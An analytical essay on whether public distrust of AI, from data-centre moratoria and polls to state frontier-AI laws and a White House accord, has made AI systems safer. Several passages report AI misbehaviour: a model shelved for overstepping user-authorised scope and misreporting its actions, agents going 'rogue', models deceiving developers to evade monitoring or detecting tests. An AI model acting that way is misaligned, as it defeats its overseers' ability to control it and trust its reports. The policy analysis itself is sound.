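The American industry expects to add data centres that use about 38 gigawatts in 2027, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts about chips and data centres, checked projects one by one to see which the moratoria would delay. In September it estimated that 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in areas with local restrictions faced delay. By October the estimate was 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts, or 11 percent, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm estimates that New York's order accounts for nearly one gigawatt of the delay.

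Most of the other moratoria do not stop the projects they were meant to stop. Some do not apply to the planned site. Others block a type of permit that the developer already has or will not need until after the moratorium expires.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure, at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch includes every project that ran into local opposition, even those that developers may have moved elsewhere, and adds up their announced budgets, while SemiAnalysis counts the capacity that a moratorium will probably make late. Local groups are stopping projects in their own towns, but the country is building nearly as much as it would have otherwise.

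Lawsuits and state law also limit the pauses. Hill County, the first county in Texas to adopt one, withdrew it after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million. Developers are suing counties in North Carolina and California. West Virginia has forbidden its towns to adopt such pauses.

Later construction is more exposed. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Texas stopped issuing some environmental permits for data centres on 21 September while officials reviewed demands on the grid and the water supply. Texas is expected to provide almost 30 percent of the capacity added in the United States in 2028, and most of that capacity is not yet under construction. A freeze of a few months there could matter more than all the town moratoria combined.

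These pauses can reduce the harm data centres do to their neighbours. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, and many of those places wanted time to write standards. Mason, Michigan, lifted its pause after less than five weeks, once it had created a new zoning district for data centres. Rules on noise, cooling water or who pays for new power lines would make the buildings safer, or at least less of a nuisance.

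The pauses in data centre construction at most delay AI systems. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that slowing construction will not stop the demand for computing power. A town that turns away a data centre gains no influence over a model trained somewhere else. If the pauses did make computing scarce, developers might train large models later, but they might also cut back on safety testing, which uses the same computers.

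### Writers, schools and children

Film and television writers won the best-known contract limits on AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios could not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers. Actors struck for 118 days that year, and studios agreed to get performers' consent, and pay them, before using digital copies of them. The disputes were about pay, credit and control. A badly written script doesn't injure anyone, so, as with the telephone exchange, there was almost no hazard to reduce.

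In April 2024, members of a nurses' union protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco against AI tools that they said put patients at risk. Like the anaesthetists who opposed Sedasys, nurses have jobs to protect, but they also see what goes wrong at the bedside. Researchers could test the nurses' claim by comparing patients' outcomes on wards with and without the tools.

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, citing harm to learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of its content. The schools chancellor reversed the decision that May, and school districts still disagree about what to allow. Such a ban does more to protect homework than pupils, who can use the same chatbot on their own phones. It may still be sensible, because pupils who let a chatbot write their essays miss the practice, but it doesn't make the chatbot safer.

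Objections to children using chatbots are the most directly about danger. Several families sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after the deaths of teenagers who had used it. In October 2025 the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with the characters. The dispute had a specific complaint and a change that somebody could make, two features it shared with the successful objections to reactors, Sedasys and robotaxis.

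### Does distrust follow the danger?

General distrust of AI does not seem to have followed the danger. Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, although the systems of 2026 can carry out long tasks that those of 2023 could not attempt, and can therefore do more damage when they go wrong. Pew's question cannot show whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more worried. But a politician or company that watched only this number would have learned nothing about AI's risks in those three years.

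Psychologists have spent longer studying a related question, whether people trust a particular algorithm when they should. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, based on their application data. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. The participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake, and those who gave it up went back to human forecasts, which had a higher error rate.

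The aversion is not universal. The same three researchers reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Forecasting experts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

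Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such findings in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which combines 163 studies with more than 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for treating someone as an individual, as in sorting large amounts of data. Otherwise, as in therapy or a job interview, they tended to prefer a human. These preferences are understandable, but neither condition measures how likely the system is to do harm, so someone might reject a good diagnostic tool because it feels impersonal or accept a bad fraud detector because it seems capable.

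### Trusting the machine too much

Some people also rely on automation when they should not. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid did not point out and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers with no aid did better at the monitoring.

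Chatbots produce the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult chatbot advice that contained deliberate mistakes in three of six cases. They scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors whose advice had none. The study was small, but the doctors had training that most users lack.

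A larger set of experiments shows why over-reliance is hard to notice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers. In one experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, and $p$ is the share of answers that the assistant gets right, access to it would raise the average score whenever

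$$25p - 15(1-p) > 0$$

or whenever $p$ is above 37.5 percent. An assistant that is right nine times in ten would raise the average by 21 points. Users would see good results almost all the time, and would have little reason to check. They also became more confident after using the assistant, even when it had misled them. That is harmless for puzzles, but it could be serious in medicine, where one wrong answer in ten may do more damage than nine right ones can make up for.

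Reliance on AI can also erode the skill people need to catch the machine's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The choice of which patients to examine without AI was not random, so other differences may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than if the centre had never used it.

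General distrust of AI does not seem to stop people from using it carelessly. In the global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, and 56 percent had made mistakes because of AI. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still paste its answer into a report. Distrust would reduce harm if it made people check the answers that matter most, but opinion polls do not measure whether it does.

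### What workers want AI agents to do

Workers' views of their own tasks are more informative than general feelings about AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that AI agents might take over. The workers favoured handing over 46 percent of the tasks, mainly to free time for more valuable work. They were most willing to give up repetitive chores such as scheduling appointments. In arts, design and media, they wanted automation for only 17 percent of tasks.

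Shao and colleagues also analysed recorded interviews with workers. About 28 percent expressed fears or other negative feelings about automation. Of these complaints, 45 percent were about the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23 percent about losing a job, and 16 percent about the lack of human qualities. Reliability was the most common concern even though workers have good reason to worry about their jobs. Most of the complaints were about the machine's work, which is evidence against the common accusation that opponents of AI use safety as a cover for defending their wages.

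AI experts also judged how much human involvement each task in the survey needed. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary. The workers may have been protecting a part of the job they enjoy, or they may have known about exceptions and difficult customers that the experts had never met. The workers answered in early 2025, before agents could do many of the tasks they can do now, so some of the doubts about reliability are probably out of date. Employers could find out which doubts still hold by letting agents do a task alongside people who know it and recording what those people correct.

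## Whether distrust has made AI systems safer

AI companies and American governments have adopted many new safety measures since 2025, but it is unclear whether public distrust caused them. Polls over the same period found about half of Americans more worried than excited about AI. In those years, AI agents also misbehaved in well-publicised incidents, experts published warnings, and companies' own staff found faults, any of which could have led to the measures.

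Direct evidence of public influence would be a legislator citing a poll as the reason for a bill, or an executive saying the company held back a model to keep people's trust. There is some evidence of both, but little of it links distrust to a particular safety rule.

### Three state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower law, SB 53. That law requires developers to publish how they manage the risk of catastrophe and makes them liable if they don't follow their own plans. It does not set safety standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

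New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same approach. The main duties in all three laws fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
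| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $3 million, for repeat violations | $3 million, for repeat violations |

California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Both states protect employees who report dangers and require the largest developers to send officials regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

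Politicians often mentioned trust when they promoted these laws. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, said that transparency was needed to "boost trust in AI", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "builds public trust", according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Both men described trust as a benefit the law would bring, which is different from saying that distrust led them to it. In the Senate analysis, nobody cites a poll, and supporters trace each of the law's main requirements to the experts' report.

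Public opinion played a more visible part in New York, where supporters and opponents of the RAISE Act both evidently thought it could affect votes. In June 2025 the polling firm Beacon Research found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill and 8 percent opposed it. Shelter (2025), in *NEW POLL*, called the result "a political opportunity", and campaigners repeated the figure when they urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill. Alex Bores, one of its two sponsors, was running for Congress and thought AI policy would help him stand out. Tech Brew (2025) reported that a $100 million political fund, backed by venture capital firms and AI companies, had chosen his campaign as its first target.

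But the poll did not prevent changes to the bill. Hochul complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Most people had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it, so their support may not have been strong enough to worry a governor. In their announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors cite expert reports and complain about millions of dollars of lobbying, but do not mention the poll.

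In Illinois, the largest companies supported the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it, and lawmakers were trying to create a national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026). A company that sells across the country would rather follow one set of rules than several. Late amendments, some of them at Anthropic's request, moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028.

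The sponsors of the Illinois AI bill gave safety reasons for it. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He also said that governments build safeguards so that people can trust new technologies. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats).

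### What the laws can change

The laws probably prevent backsliding more than they raise standards. Supporters of SB 53 argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what the companies already did voluntarily. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 it risks a fine if it ignores its published plan.

California has no reliable way to find out whether a company is following its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits address this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as moving from documenting safety measures to demonstrating that they work.

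The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the documents they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky.

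The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the full duties, and a much smaller share for the companies at the frontier.

The rules on reporting may be more useful. Cruise lost its Californian permits partly because it left the worst part of a crash out of its account to regulators. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. California's emergency office must produce yearly summaries of serious incidents from January 2027, and Illinois must do so from January 2029. These summaries should eventually help researchers see whether serious incidents are becoming more or less frequent, although a reliable hazard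 rate would also require data on how much people use the models.

Experts supplied most of the content of the three laws, and distrust probably made the bills easier to pass and harder to oppose in public. It is too early to say whether any of the laws has reduced harm, because two have not taken effect and the third is less than a year old.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 commits companies to four layers of control. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them:

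- The company monitors its models during training and use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor assesses these safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding".

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

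This is one of the clearest cases of public fear leading to a safety measure. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the White House meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said there that the public needs to be confident that the technology works as intended. Trump said the executives would try to calm opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. These measures might help people living near data centres, but they would not change how AI systems behave.

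The accord also had other causes. Several chief executives had just called for a slowdown after AI agents went rogue in a number of incidents. Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from those calls, came up with the accord, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. A company that opposes a slowdown has a reason to propose something milder. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, and the text contained no penalties.

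So far the accord has done more to reassure people than to make AI systems safer. An audit makes a model safer only if the auditor can find a fault and the company then has to fix it. The accord could still move in that direction, since the administration is considering making it law.

The federal government has acted more forcefully in response to a danger that a company disclosed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was a powerful hacking tool. In June, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the government's later framework for evaluating frontier models to the same announcement. The government's response seems to have slowed the technology, at least briefly, but it was prompted by a specific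 capability, and there is little sign that public pressure played a part.

The government finished that framework in August and kept it secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Even if there are good security reasons for the secrecy, outside researchers can't check whether the tests are any good, and a distrustful public has no more reason for confidence than before.

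### Decisions inside the companies

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal tests. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the tests concerned whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

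OpenAI's own staff found the fault, so they deserve most of the credit. But the next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the company's caution with public feeling, telling CNBC that OpenAI had to make confident safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One television interview is weak evidence, and a company that cared only about its customers' work might also have shelved a model that exceeded its instructions. Still, this is the closest example of an executive citing distrust as a reason for holding back.

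OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra probably prevented some harm, because the model would have done worse than the one people were already using. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also planned to keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model for research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

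In October 2026 Anthropic also announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. The evaluators can publish their findings, but both companies may redact some information. No law required these arrangements, though the accord had recently made outside assessment a commitment. Distrust is a plausible motive, because companies gain more from an independent opinion when few people trust them, but nobody has demonstrated that it was one.

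The government had already begun testing models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements that allow it to do so, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The legal question is whether the companies treated customers unfairly or deceived them, though distrust may have made the investigation popular. The investigation could lead to changes in how the models work, but so far its known results are demands for documents and testimony.

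Character.AI's restriction on under-18s changed a product much more directly. It followed lawsuits by particular families rather than general unease about AI. It should reduce harm from that service if the age checks work, but teenagers who move to another chatbot may be no safer.

### How distrust could act as a brake

Distrust can make an accident more expensive for the company that causes it. Suppose a precaution would reduce a company's chance of a serious accident from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. If the accident would cost the company $100 million in damages, the precaution is worth $1 million a year. If angry customers and regulators would cost it another $2 billion, the precaution is worth $21 million a year.

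The same calculation gives the company a stronger reason to hide an accident, and worry about its reputation seems to have contributed to Cruise's incomplete account of its crash. Distrust is therefore more likely to make companies careful when they have to report incidents and their employees can safely speak up, as the three state laws are meant to ensure.

Distrust also creates demand for proof of safety, such as audits and safety cases. But most people cannot judge that proof, so a company might satisfy them with an impressive document that has little substance. Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, worried that the original bill would have let his next-door neighbour serve as an auditor. Later amendments set out who may do the job. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors had no established standards to apply, which is a weakness whatever the group's reasons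 for raising it.

Finally, distrust may give researchers more time to work on safety. How much this helps depends on the length of the delay and what researchers do with it. The local pauses on data centres hold up about as much computing capacity as the American industry expects to add in three weeks of 2027. Holding back one faulty model for a few weeks, as OpenAI did, seems more useful than slowing every project slightly, because engineers know what they are trying to fix. Extra time also helps less if the findings soon become obsolete.

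### How it could lead only to delay

Public pressure falls mainly on what people can see, such as a data centre at the edge of town or a chatbot on a child's phone. A company can postpone a product while its staff keep using the unreleased model to write code and run experiments. An internal model may have more access to sensitive systems than the version customers get, and the public would not know it existed.

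This is a serious objection to boycotts, but the new laws partly answer it because the Californian and Illinois rules on internal use apply whether or not the company ever sells the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers in Illinois will also have to review their safeguards before extensive internal use. Evaluators working inside a laboratory can examine internal models too. The experts' report in California had recommended managing the risks of internal use, but the public rarely complains about them.

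The industry often warns that resistance will drive AI development elsewhere. Trump said that data centres would go overseas if opposition to them continued. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that SB 53's vague definitions could push AI development out of California or abroad. Whether this happens depends on what a rule covers. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can build it elsewhere. It is harder to escape a rule by moving offices if the rule applies to anyone who offers a model to the state's residents. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI laws represent about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a developer that left those states to avoid publishing a safety plan would give up a lot of business.

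OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law after California's had taken effect, so they probably found such rules tolerable, though they might not accept stricter ones. A foreign developer with no American customers would be beyond the reach of any U.S. state, so preventing the most dangerous uses would require agreements between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he did not want to cooperate too much.

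Users can move as well. Suppose a careful company's model causes 1 unit of harm per million uses and a less guarded rival causes 4. New restrictions halve the careful company's rate to 0.5, but a share $s$ of its users switch to the rival. The average harm falls only if

$$0.5(1-s) + 4s < 1$$

which requires $s$ to be below 1/7, or about 14 percent. If more users than that leave, the restrictions do more harm than good. A rule that covers both companies avoids the problem, but the three state laws place their full duties only on large developers. The Chamber of Progress pointed out that a threshold based on the cost of computing could miss smaller models that pose real risks. It is difficult to impose duties on every small developer without burdening harmless ones, so some gap will probably remain.

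### One company's care and everyone's reputation

Polls usually ask about "AI" rather than about Anthropic or Meta. If people judge the whole industry together, a company that spends heavily on safety shares the benefit with careless competitors.

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In his model, employers know only part of each worker's record, so they also judge workers by the past behaviour of the group. If the group has a bad reputation, employers give even an honest newcomer jobs in which honesty earns little. The newcomer then has less reason to stay honest, and the bad reputation persists. One bad period can damage a group's reputation for a long time, even after the people responsible have left.

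A simplified calculation shows the effect on AI companies. Let $V$ be the value to a company of full public trust, $N$ the number of companies of equal size, and $q$ the chance that the public judges a company on its own record. Otherwise people judge it by the industry average, to which it contributes one part in $N$. The reward for being careful is

$$V\left(q + \frac{1-q}{N}\right)$$

Suppose there are six companies, trust is worth 100 and care costs 40. If the public can judge a company separately only 10 percent of the time, care earns the company 25, which is less than it costs. At 70 percent, care earns 75. Care is worthwhile for reputation alone only if this percentage, $q$, is above 28.

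Better information about each company helps people tell careful developers from careless ones, which more distrust cannot do if it falls equally on everyone. California could suspend Cruise and leave Waymo on the road because regulators had evidence about each of them. For AI, the state summaries of serious incidents will be anonymised, which may encourage honest reporting but will not help people compare developers. The Illinois audits will be more useful for this, because each company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its own report.

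A shared reputation can also lead companies to supervise one another, as American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. Signatories to the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share practices, which may be a weaker attempt at the same thing. A federal regulator also oversaw the nuclear companies, while a company that breaks the accord faces no formal penalty.

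### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The objectors who won useful rules in the historical cases had a specific complaint, a regulator able to check it and a change that somebody could make. Unlike "AI is moving too fast", "the agent did something its user had not authorised" is a specific complaint, and OpenAI tested for almost exactly that problem. Workers who use agents every day are well placed to notice such faults, as firefighters were with robotaxis. Only staff and the few outsiders with access can see faults in unreleased models, so whistleblowers matter more with AI than they did with elevators or threshing machines.

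The second condition, a capable regulator, is only partly met. The states can collect reports and seek fines, but their laws do not let an official order a developer to redesign a model or withhold it from sale. Federal officials kept models off the market in June 2026, but they had to use export controls. No American agency has a general power to demand evidence before an AI model is used, as the FDA could before anyone used Sedasys on an American patient outside a trial.

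Many possible changes are cheap enough for a company to accept, such as limiting what an agent may open, recording its actions and requiring approval before it spends money or deletes files. Requiring a person to approve every step would remove most of the saving, as would putting a human monitor in every robotaxi. Regulators could set stricter limits for agents that control a water system than for those that arrange meetings.

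Delaying AI also tends to cause fewer deaths than delaying nuclear power did. Most AI agents replace people working at computers, and that work rarely kills anyone. There are exceptions, such as medical uses where a better diagnosis could save patients now, so rules for particular uses would be better than a general delay.

### Harm before release

The harm sum used for the earlier cases assumes that a technology does harm only when people use it. An automatic elevator that nobody has installed cannot crush a passenger. An AI model might do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, for instance by breaking into an outside computer system. The sum therefore needs another term:

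$$H = \sum_t \left( n_t h_t + m_t g_t + d_t \right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the harm from development and internal use in year $t$. A boycott reduces the number of uses, $n_t$, but not $d_t$. If companies respond to weak sales by keeping their best models for their own research, $d_t$ could rise. Illinois lawmakers seem to have had such harm in mind, since their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use.

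Testing is also harder than in the earlier cases, because an AI model may detect that it is being tested. The low-oxygen readings in the Sedasys trial did not depend on any such detection. Some AI models also give inaccurate accounts of what they have done, a fault that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, so evaluators need records of a model's actions that do not come from the model.

The technology may also change before the rules take effect. Wisor estimated in 2026 that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow more than twentyfold between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audits. The estimate may be too high, but even with much slower growth, the first auditors would examine systems quite unlike those the legislators discussed.

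An AI model may also be impossible to withdraw. Ethicon could take Sedasys off the market, and California could order Cruise's driverless cars off the road. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or a thief copies them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. Early adoption is much harder to justify when withdrawal is impossible, so the case for demanding evidence before release is stronger for such models.
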